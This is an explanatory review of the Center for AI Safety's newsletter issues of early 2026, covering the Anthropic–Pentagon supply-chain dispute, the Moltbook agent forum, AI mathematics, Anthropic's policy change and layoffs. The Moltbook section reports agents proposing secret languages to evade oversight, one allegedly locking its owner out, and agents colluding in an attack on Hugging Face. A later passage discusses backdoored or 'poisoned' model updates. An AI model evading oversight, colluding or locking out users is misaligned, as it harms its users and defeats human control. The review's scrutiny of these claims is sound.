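# The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, January–March 2026

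## What was the AI Safety Newsletter, and what did its three issues contain?

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free email newsletter about artificial intelligence and its risks, for general readers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since 2023. Three issues came out in the first quarter of 2026: #68 on 2 February, #69 on 13 March and #70 on 24 March. Together they contain eight articles and fifty one-sentence news items. The US military's use of AI takes up more space than any other subject.

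CAIS describes itself in the newsletter's podcast notes as a "research and field-building nonprofit". Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI by conducting safety research, building the field of safety researchers and advocating for safety standards. It also runs a compute cluster for safety projects. In a job advertisement, *Newsletter Editor*, CAIS calls itself a "research and advocacy organization". The advocacy matters when reading the newsletter, because CAIS argues for safety standards and also reports on companies that loosen theirs. Dan Hendrycks, whom the newsletter directory Reletter lists as director of CAIS, shares the newsletter's byline.

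The newsletter began as a weekly. CAIS posted issues #7, #8 and #9 to the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 May, 30 May and 6 June 2023. By issue #3, the opening greeting included the words "No technical background required", which also open all three issues of early 2026. For "highly technical safety news", CAIS recommends a sister publication, the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which Hendrycks also writes.

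Each issue is also released as a podcast episode. The company TYPE III AUDIO supplies the narration, which the audio links label as AI narration. The episode for #68 went online about two minutes after the text. The podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 78 episodes by May 2026, 31 of them from 2023, but the 78 include readings of some other CAIS publications. CAIS also cross-posts issues to forums that many people in AI safety use. The Effective Altruism Forum series goes back to #1, and #70 appeared on the forum LessWrong with the two halves of its headline swapped.

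### The three issues

An issue opens with a greeting, a one-sentence summary and a hiring notice. The main stories follow in two or three articles, each with its own heading. The issue ends with "In Other News", a list of one-sentence items normally grouped under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society.

| Issue | Date (2026) | Days since previous issue | Byline | Main stories | Brief items |
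|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #68 | 2 February | 47 | Nick Stockton, Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Moltbook Sparks Safety Concerns; Pentagon Mandates "AI-First" Strategy; AI Solves Open Math Problems | 20 |
| #69 | 13 March | 39 | Alice Blair (first-named author) | Pentagon Declares Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk to National Security; Anthropic Drops Core Safety Commitment | 21 |
| #70 | 24 March | 11 | Alice Blair, Laura Hiscott, Dan Hendrycks | AI-Driven Layoffs; AI Automation of Warfare; Pro-Human Open Letter | 9 |

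The newsletter's RSS feed lists only one name per issue, Stockton for #68 and Blair for #69. The audio link for #68 gives a fuller byline of Stockton, Hendrycks and CAIS. On LessWrong, Blair, Hiscott and "Dan H" (Hendrycks's name on the forum) signed #70.

The lead story of #68, *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, was about a social network where AI agents post and people may only watch. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The second story covered a Pentagon directive to put new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) into military use within 30 days of their release. The third was about an entrepreneur who used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to settle an open problem in mathematics.

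Both main stories in #69, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, were about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The newsletter calls the Department of Defense the "Department of War" (DoW), the Trump administration's name for it. One story covered the DoW's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. This designation is a government finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it restricts the supplier's role in defense contracts. The other story covered a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous.

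In #70, *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, Blair and colleagues covered job cuts at technology companies, AI in military targeting, and an open letter calling for human control over AI.

The eight main stories take about 23 minutes in total to read aloud. The shortest, on Anthropic's policy, takes about a minute and a half, and the longest, on the supply chain risk designation, takes just under five minutes. The three military stories take up ten of the 23 minutes.

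The brief items cover a much wider range of topics and fit their headings only loosely. Under Civil Society, #68 lists a US Air Force test of AI battle planning and a report that Chinese engineers had copied the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The same heading in #69 covers job cuts at two technology companies and a labor-market study by Anthropic. #70 has no Civil Society list.

Some news became more prominent from one issue to the next. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon got two sentences inside a main story in #68 and was the lead story in #69. Job cuts at Block and Atlassian were a brief item in #69 and part of the lead story in #70, eleven days later. Other news changed between issues. According to a brief item in #69, the chip company NVIDIA had reportedly stopped making its H200 chips for China. In a brief item in #70, CAIS reported that NVIDIA's chief executive,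 Jensen Huang, had said production was restarting, but didn't refer back to the earlier item.

### Rhythm and staff

Issue #67 came out on 17 December 2025. Its lead story was President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, a step toward preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Issues #68, #69 and #70 followed at intervals of 47, 39 and 11 days. CAIS's *Sitemap* (2026) confirms that no other issue appeared in between. A weekly newsletter would have published twelve or thirteen issues from January to March.

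Because of the gaps between issues, some of the news was old by the time it appeared. Issue #68, published in February, covered Chinese draft rules for companion apps from late December and a blackout that had stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco the same month. Two of the Government items in #69 were about four weeks old.

CAIS was looking for an editor at the time, and all three issues open with the line "We're hiring an editor!" The line does not appear in #67 and had gone from the hiring notice by #71 on 10 April. In the advertisement, CAIS describes the newsletter as a weekly and seeks someone to "own" its publication from story selection to release. The executive director would give high-level approval to the stories early in the week, and a round of revisions would come before release. Under this procedure, the head of CAIS has a say in what the newsletter covers, but the advertisement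 is undated and describes how the work should run, which may not match how Stockton and Blair did it. Stockton was the first-named author of #66 to #68, and Blair took over with #69.

CAIS later marked the position as filled. Laura Hiscott, who is listed second on #70, is listed first on every issue from #74 in June to #86 in November, which suggests that she took the job. According to the newsletter's archive page, ten issues appeared between 21 July and 24 November 2026, exactly fourteen days apart. At that pace, the first quarter would have had six issues. This is still half the frequency given in the job advertisement, and a forum page for the *AI Safety Newsletter* still describes it as weekly.

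### Editorial method

Nearly every paragraph of a main story starts with a few words in bold. Some are labels, such as "How Moltbook works," but many are complete claims, such as "The Pentagon is thoroughly integrating AI." The bold text lets readers skim a story quickly, but it loses some precision. In #70, for instance, a bold line refers to layoffs affecting "almost half of some companies", but the highest figure in the paragraph under it is 40 percent, at Block. The others are 20 percent at Meta and 10 percent each at Atlassian and Amazon.

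The newsletter's evidence is in its links. The layoffs story calls the trend "growing" and "contested", and each adjective links to a different website, one tracking AI-related job losses and the other questioning whether AI is the cause. Anyone who listens to the podcast or reads a plain-text copy misses both sources. The links are often good. Stockton and Hendrycks linked the Pentagon's memorandum itself, and Blair linked Trump's and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's own posts on the Anthropic dispute, along with Anthropic's new policy. Others are careless. In #68 the link for the "Pax Silica" initiative, a US offer of AI infrastructure to allies, opens the State Department's home page, and the link for a *New York Times* investigation opens a Google search. Two more links contain tracking tags from other AI newsletters, The Neuron and Forward Future, where someone at CAIS probably found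 the stories.

The writers used words like "reportedly", "allegedly" and "ostensibly" for claims they had not confirmed. They also gave their own opinions in the same even tone as the reporting, often without a source. Stockton and Hendrycks wrote of Moltbook, "These results are a harbinger." The layoffs story cites a *Fortune* article skeptical of AI's role and an essay warning of an economic collapse. It then says, without a link, that "it seems plausible" that more than 20 percent of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area will lose their jobs within the year.

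The best-known phrase of this kind is in #69, where Blair wrote in bold, again without a link, that competitive pressures "are creating a race to the bottom on frontier AI safety". The paragraph first gives Anthropic's reasoning that a company that kept stricter commitments alone would fall behind its rivals and do little to reduce the overall risk. Blair then concludes that looser commitments speed up development, and that faster development gives every company a reason to loosen them further. The paragraph does not mark the shift from Anthropic's argument to Blair's own.

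Competition is an old theme at CAIS. The headline of issue #9, in June 2023, already included the words "Competitive Pressures". In #68, Stockton and Hendrycks gave the same explanation for the Pentagon's retreat from its earlier caution, this time linking to a 2023 paper by Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Within six weeks, the newsletter had used competition to explain the conduct of both a government department and a private company, and the only source it offered for that explanation was the work of CAIS's own director.

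### References to CAIS's own work

None of the eight main stories in early 2026 was about a CAIS product, although earlier issues had sometimes led with one. Issue #65, in October 2025, led with the Remote Labor Index, a test CAIS built with the data company Scale AI to measure how much paid computer work AI can do. Issue #66 led with the AI Dashboard, a CAIS website that ranks frontier models by capability and risk.

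References to CAIS's work appear within and around the stories instead. The most frequent are to AI Frontiers, a website for expert commentary. Its articles appear once in #68, three times in #69 (once under each heading of the brief items) and once in #70, where the main story on warfare cites David Kirichenko's argument that AI is eroding the norms of war in Ukraine. CAIS founded AI Frontiers and announced it in issue #51, in April 2025, but the writers did not mention the connection in any of these five places. The closest they came to disclosing it was the "See also" list at the end of #68, which includes AI Frontiers alongside CAIS's paper on superintelligence strategy, its safety course and the AI Dashboard.

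Links to CAIS's own work within the stories are easier to miss. The Moltbook story links to CAIS's textbook for an account of complex systems, and the layoffs story cites CAIS's AI Dashboard as evidence that AI still automates little knowledge work on average. Neither is a bad source for the point.

The notices are clearly advertisements. Besides the editor's post, #68 advertises five jobs at CAIS, and #69 and #70 each advertise three, along with unnamed "other roles". #69 also has a notice for the AI and Society Fellowship, a funded three-month summer program at CAIS for scholars in economics, law and related fields. The notice appears between the main stories and the brief items, under a heading one size larger than those of the news stories.

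### Readership

The sign-up page of the *AI Safety Newsletter* lists "Over 23,000 subscribers", without a date. On the archive page, issues #75 to #86 drew between 16 and 56 reader reactions each, with the most for #80, on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The LessWrong copy of #70 scored 8, and the first four issues scored between 35 and 56 on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Forum scores reflect members' votes, so they are a poor guide to how many people read a newsletter sent mainly by email.

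## What did it report about Anthropic and the Pentagon, and was it right?

CAIS reported the main events correctly and was right that Hegseth had gone beyond the DoW's legal powers. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the DoW could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two claims about automated warfare in #70 are weaker because one has no source and the other lacks the date and context needed to understand it. CAIS also explained little of the DoW's reasoning.

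### The "AI-first" memo

Hegseth issued the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on 9 January 2026. In #68, Stockton and Hendrycks described its 30-day rule for new frontier models, which they inferred would leave little time for safety testing. They also described a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly to waive technical and regulatory constraints not set by statute. They picked out three of the memo's seven "Pace Setting Projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Agent Network was to build AI agents that automate battle management and the "kill chain", the steps from choosing a target to striking it. GenAI.mil gives all military personnel access to frontier models.

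Stockton and Hendrycks missed the clause that mattered most for what followed. In the memo they linked, under a heading that ends "In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every DoW contract for AI services. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, quoted the clause in August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Stockton and Hendrycks did report that Anthropic was resisting the use of its models for autonomous targeting and surveillance, but they presented this as a clash between a hurried military and the industry's "safety culture" rather than a dispute over that contract term.

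### How the dispute unfolded

The DoW's demand predated the memo. Judge Lin found that US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic's terms for the DoW had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the DoW gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the DoW told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

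Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

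Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he mainly objected that today's models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and he offered to work with the DoW on making them more reliable. He also accepted that the DoW could choose another supplier and promised to help with the changeover.

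President Trump replied on Truth Social on 27 February, ordering "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the DoW and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the DoW to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that, "effective immediately", no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. #69 dates the DoW's announcement of the designation to 5 March. That day, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

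In #69 Blair described the two restrictions correctly and put the events in the right order. But Blair described Trump's post only as cancelling "their contract with Anthropic", when it banned Anthropic across the whole government. The Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration were among the civilian agencies that cut off Claude within days. A brief item in #70 mentioned a possible executive order banning Anthropic's products from government use, but left out that Trump had already ordered agencies to stop using them.

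Blair also left out the ultimatum and the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* mentioned both in late February. The threat became evidence in court, where Judge Lin reasoned that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

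### The DoW's case

Issue #69 gave the DoW's reasons in one sentence. Blair wrote that Michael was concerned that "the loyalties of Anthropic AIs could be subverted", possibly causing sabotage during an operation. Blair did not name the suspected saboteur, but Michael identified it as Anthropic in his memo.

Part of the DoW's case, as Hegseth put it, was that the president and his officials decide how the military fights, and that a supplier must not be able to veto their decisions through its terms of service. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. By that account, the dispute was over who sets the limits on the military's use of Claude. Even The Argument, which called the government's threats "nuts", granted that the DoW could have turned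 down a contract with conditions it disliked.

Michael made the security argument in a four-page memo of 2 March. He described Claude as a "black box" under the control of a hostile party, which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic, he warned, could try to disable the model or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He cited the company's conduct as well:

- **Approval of exceptions.** Michael later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the DoW would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the two restrictions.
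- **Questions about an operation.** An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connect this to Palantir, a defense software company, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working.
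- **Public statements.** Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity and of growing more hostile in the press.

Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once a model is running on DoW systems, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Any update is a new model that the DoW and outside cloud providers test before approving. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the DoW that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

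The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

This narrower argument is harder to dismiss, because the military will want new versions of Claude, Anthropic trains every one of them, and a test can miss a hidden flaw. Judge Lin replied that many defense IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. She also doubted that the DoW feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials and Anthropic were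 discussing how the government might use Mythos, the company's new model for finding security flaws.

### Did Hegseth's ban on contractors exceed his authority?

In #69, Blair wrote that barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic was "outside of the Department of War's authority". The Justice Department later conceded in Lin's court that no statute supported the ban, and did not defend it. Its lawyers also said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

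If anything, Blair understated the problem by calling these restrictions "proposed". Hegseth had put them into force at once and never withdrew them. Several law firms sent alerts saying defense contractors might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Judge Lin treated the post as a final order and ruled it unlawful.

Blair described the designation too broadly, as a ban on Anthropic's products "in any defense contracts". The chief information officer's instructions of 5 March covered all such contracts, but the government said in court that the designation itself would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a DoW national security system.

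### Was the designation meant for foreign adversaries?

Citing an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, Blair called the designation a questionable use of a power "meant for foreign adversaries, not contract disputes". Whether that is right depends on the law involved, and the DoW used two. Blair mentioned neither law, although Anthropic had challenged both designations in court on 9 March, four days before #69 came out.

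The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The DoW's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". That wording supports Blair, although "hostile elements" need not be foreign. Judge Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She did not rule that an American company could never qualify.

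The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Its definition of supply chain risk doesn't mention an "adversary" and includes the broader verb "manipulate". In September, two of the three judges on a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that it covers manipulation by "any person", with or without a bad motive. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk.

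Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" refers to deliberate subversion by deceptive means because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, took a similar view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argued that the majority had turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

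Blair's claim therefore fits section 3252 much better than FASCSA. By April, CAIS was describing both laws as "intended for adversaries and saboteurs". The D.C. Circuit has since rejected that reading of FASCSA.

### The lawsuits since March

That description comes from *AISN #71*, which followed up on the dispute on 10 April. By then Anthropic had won the initial ruling in one court and lost it in the other. On 26 March, two days after #70, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the case on 2 April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation.

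CAIS reported all of this and explained the sabotage argument better than Blair had in March. The coverage still leaned toward Anthropic. CAIS quoted Lin calling the DoW's conduct "Orwellian", but covered the D.C. Circuit's refusal in one sentence without giving the court's reasons. According to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges had weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against letting courts manage how the DoW obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

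| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Suspension refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the DoW, 2–1, 25 September |
| Latest position | Designation set aside | Designation in force; rehearing petition pending on 20 November |

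CAIS predicted in #71 that Anthropic would probably win in California, and it did. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, as section 3252 requires. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the DoW free to choose another supplier.

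A month later the D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive. It concluded that the DoW had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, Bot Mutiny reported, so both rulings can stand. The DoW can still exclude Claude from its supply chain. Hegseth celebrated on X, writing "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

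On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

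### Project Maven, OpenAI and the war in Iran

In #70 Blair and colleagues connected the dispute to Project Maven, a military system that combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and other data with AI recommendations. They wrote that Maven used Anthropic's model and let the military manage a complete kill chain in one program. They then described Anthropic's refusal to allow "autonomous kill chains". That restriction applied only to weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but readers could easily assume from this account that Anthropic objected to Maven. Amodei listed "operational planning" among the military uses of Claude that the company supported.

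In the story, Blair and colleagues reported that Maven lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, a figure they credited to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They did not say when CSET made the comparison, which unit it concerned, or whether the 20 people were in an exercise or in combat. Without those details, the figure is poor evidence of how much the military as a whole had automated by March 2026.

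The claim about OpenAI has even less support. Blair and colleagues wrote, without citing a source, that the DoW "eventually agreed to a contract with OpenAI that allows autonomous kill chains". "Eventually" is misleading, since OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the DoW's break with Anthropic. The newsletter's only earlier mention of the contract's terms, a brief item in #69, reported that OpenAI had amended the agreement to prohibit domestic surveillance and that skeptics found the wording vague. In a message to staff published by The Information, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, but it suggests that the deal came with at least some stated safeguards. Only the contract's wording on weapons could settle whether it allows autonomous kill chains, and Blair and colleagues did not quote it.

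Issue #70 gave Ukraine as its example of automated warfare in progress. It did not mention the US-Israeli war on Iran, which had begun more than three weeks earlier, on 28 February. AI targeting in Iran first came up in #71, in a brief item about Iranian threats to strike American data centers in the Middle East.

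## How well have its stories on AI behavior, mathematics, safety promises and jobs held up?

The mathematics story has held up best. Stockton and Hendrycks included sensible caveats, though AI progress soon made them outdated. The Moltbook story has held up worst, because people had written or prompted much of the material that alarmed readers. Blair was right that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy but misdescribed the promise it gave up. The numbers in the layoffs story were roughly right, but its claim that Amazon attributed its cuts to AI was wrong, and its forecast had no source.

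### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the software engineer Peter Steinberger that lets a language model handle a person's calendar, messages and purchases. Each agent's owner writes text files that set its personality and posting rules. The program wakes the agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. Moltbook also supplied a file of suggested topics, such as asking for advice on a tricky problem.

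Under the headline "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior", Stockton and Hendrycks gave five examples. Agents proposed an "agent-only language" to evade human oversight, one called for encrypted channels, another posted an encrypted message about sharing resources, and another listed what it would need to survive without its owner. In the fifth example, an agent told to "save the environment" spammed other agents and then "allegedly" locked its owner out of all accounts until someone unplugged it. Stockton and Hendrycks later conceded that it was "not always clear" whether agents had really produced the posts or people had faked or prompted them. This weakens the headline's claim, since a post dictated by a person is weak evidence of how an agent behaves.

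The only source for the lock-out was a post on X by Kat Woods. A reader commenting on the issue asked how confident CAIS was that it had happened, and whether there was convincing evidence that it wasn't a prank. On LessWrong, *Welcome to Moltbook* disagreed with Woods, arguing that a person could have instructed, inspired or even written any given viral post, although most of the activity on the site was real. Blair had a better example in a brief item in #69, an account that came from the person involved. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her own OpenClaw agent had briefly escaped her control and that she had run to unplug the computer.

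Doubts about the viral posts surfaced early. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI and has no obvious motive to play them down, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He found that two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" (quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*) and that the third showed a post that didn't exist. On the day #68 came out, Brown (2026) reported in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* that one of these two posts proposed a language for agents and came from a bot whose owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs. This post closely resembles the first example in #68 and may be the same one. Business Today (2026) reported that a person posing as a bot wrote a post calling for private spaces, which the OpenAI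 cofounder Andrej Karpathy had shared.

Stockton and Hendrycks wrote that humans "may observe but are not permitted to post" on Moltbook, but the rule was easy to break. The security firm Wiz found that the site had left its database open, exposing keys that let anyone post as any agent. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, and that the site did not check whether an agent was an AI or a simple script, as Fortune (2026) reported.

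Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to measure how much of the posting was autonomous. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, relied on timing. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals because OpenClaw wakes it on a schedule, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each author with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Clockwork posting scores near 0 and very erratic posting scores above 1. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and could classify 9,838 authors:

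- 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous.
- 54.8 percent scored above 1.0, which Li counted as human-influenced.
- 29.9 percent fell in between.

Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none was clearly autonomous. Talk of consciousness, the mock religion "Crustafarianism" and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts that posted erratically. Anti-human manifestos began with an account in the middle group, but the manifestos' share of posts fell sevenfold after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's file of suggestions. Li could not settle the origin of the "secret language" posts, which #68 listed first.

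The percentages are rough because Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and 82 percent of authors had posted too rarely to classify. The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, since one that woke every four hours but posted at random on half its visits would score about 0.7. Li's main check, the shutdown, is also ambiguous. Erratic posters made up 87.7 percent of authors active in the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as evidence that people returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a rise in the autonomous share after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did. Li's finding about the viral themes is more convincing, because Stewart traced individual accounts and also found people behind prominent posts.

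Even an agent that posts on schedule follows its owner's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares Moltbook's agents to "a programmable persona", because the owner's files determine what an agent believes and which topics it discusses. The study also describes how people got around agent verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions meant for other agents. Li found that four accounts, apparently run as one operation, had written 32 percent of the comments in an early sample, nearly all on a single day. The main risk Moltbook exposed was that people could manipulate agents on a large scale. Stockton and Hendrycks mentioned human interference only as a reason to doubt the posts.

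The newsletter's prediction that Moltbook was "a harbinger" has held up better than its examples. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Erdős Problem #397

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand open questions. Problem #397 is about the central binomial coefficients, C(2n, n), which count the ways to choose n things from 2n. The first few are 2, 6, 20 and 70. The question is whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of these numbers equals a product of others, with no number used twice.

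Stockton and Hendrycks told readers that the problem asked whether a pattern would go on forever or whether "a hidden number" would finally break it. This is misleading, because no single number could settle the question. A disproof needs infinitely many equalities. One family that works takes any whole number a of at least 2, sets c = 8a² + 8a + 1, and gives:

C(2a, a) × C(4a+4, 2a+2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a+2, a+1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c+2, c+1)

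The proof uses the fact that moving from n to n+1 multiplies C(2n, n) by 2(2n+1)/(n+1). After canceling, the two sides are equal if 2(2c+1)/(c+1) equals (4a+1)(4a+3)/(2a+1)². The choice of c makes 2c+1 equal to (4a+1)(4a+3) and c+1 equal to 2(2a+1)², so the condition holds. With a = 2, for example, 6 × 924 × C(98, 49) equals 20 × 70 × C(100, 50). Every larger a gives another solution, so the answer to the problem is no.

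The entrepreneur and researcher Neel Somani obtained the disproof with GPT-5.2 Pro. He then had a second model translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, confirmed the result.

Stockton and Hendrycks also passed on Tao's warning against reading too much into such successes. Erdős's problems range from very hard to fairly easy. Some may have stayed open because few people had tried them, and others may already have solutions somewhere in the literature. The last point has some bearing on #397, because TechCrunch reported in January that the model, while working on it, came across a 2013 post in which the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies had solved a similar problem.

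The story's short history of AI mathematics is less careful. Stockton and Hendrycks wrote that the best models of 2022 could not reliably do much more than simple addition and subtraction. But in June 2022, Google's Minerva model answered about half the questions in MATH, a set of high school competition problems. They also wrote, correctly, that frontier models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. General models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July, but the story links instead to a paper on AlphaGeometry2, a specialized system that solves only geometry problems.

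CAIS returned to the subject in #74, on 3 June, after an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. The Center for AI Safety (2026) reminded readers that experts had called the earlier problems relatively obscure, then quoted Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, who called this the first really clear case of AI solving "a really well-known unsolved maths problem". The mathematician Will Sawin soon used the AI's reasoning to find an even better arrangement. In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, Google DeepMind researchers described how a model had resolved nine other Erdős problems on its own.

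One of the main caveats in #68 was thus out of date within four months. By December 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It had also helped show that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down even without an outside force, in work that Tao described in November.

### Anthropic's safety commitment

In #69, Blair wrote that Anthropic had "removed their commitment to never release catastrophically harmful AI". Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in late February. In the previous version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level.

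Blair's "never" is too strong, because the old policy allowed Anthropic to release a dangerous model with adequate safeguards. The promise also covered training, so "release" is too narrow. In a footnote to the old policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and put the world at serious risk.

Version 3.0 separates the measures that Anthropic will take by itself from those it recommends to the whole industry. It adds regular public reports on risk and a published plan for safety work. *TIME* magazine reported in February that Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Blair was right that this is a weaker promise, because if Anthropic were in second place, it could now keep training a model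 that the old policy would have required it to stop training.

Blair fairly described Anthropic's main argument, which was about falling behind its rivals. Anthropic also had other reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements.

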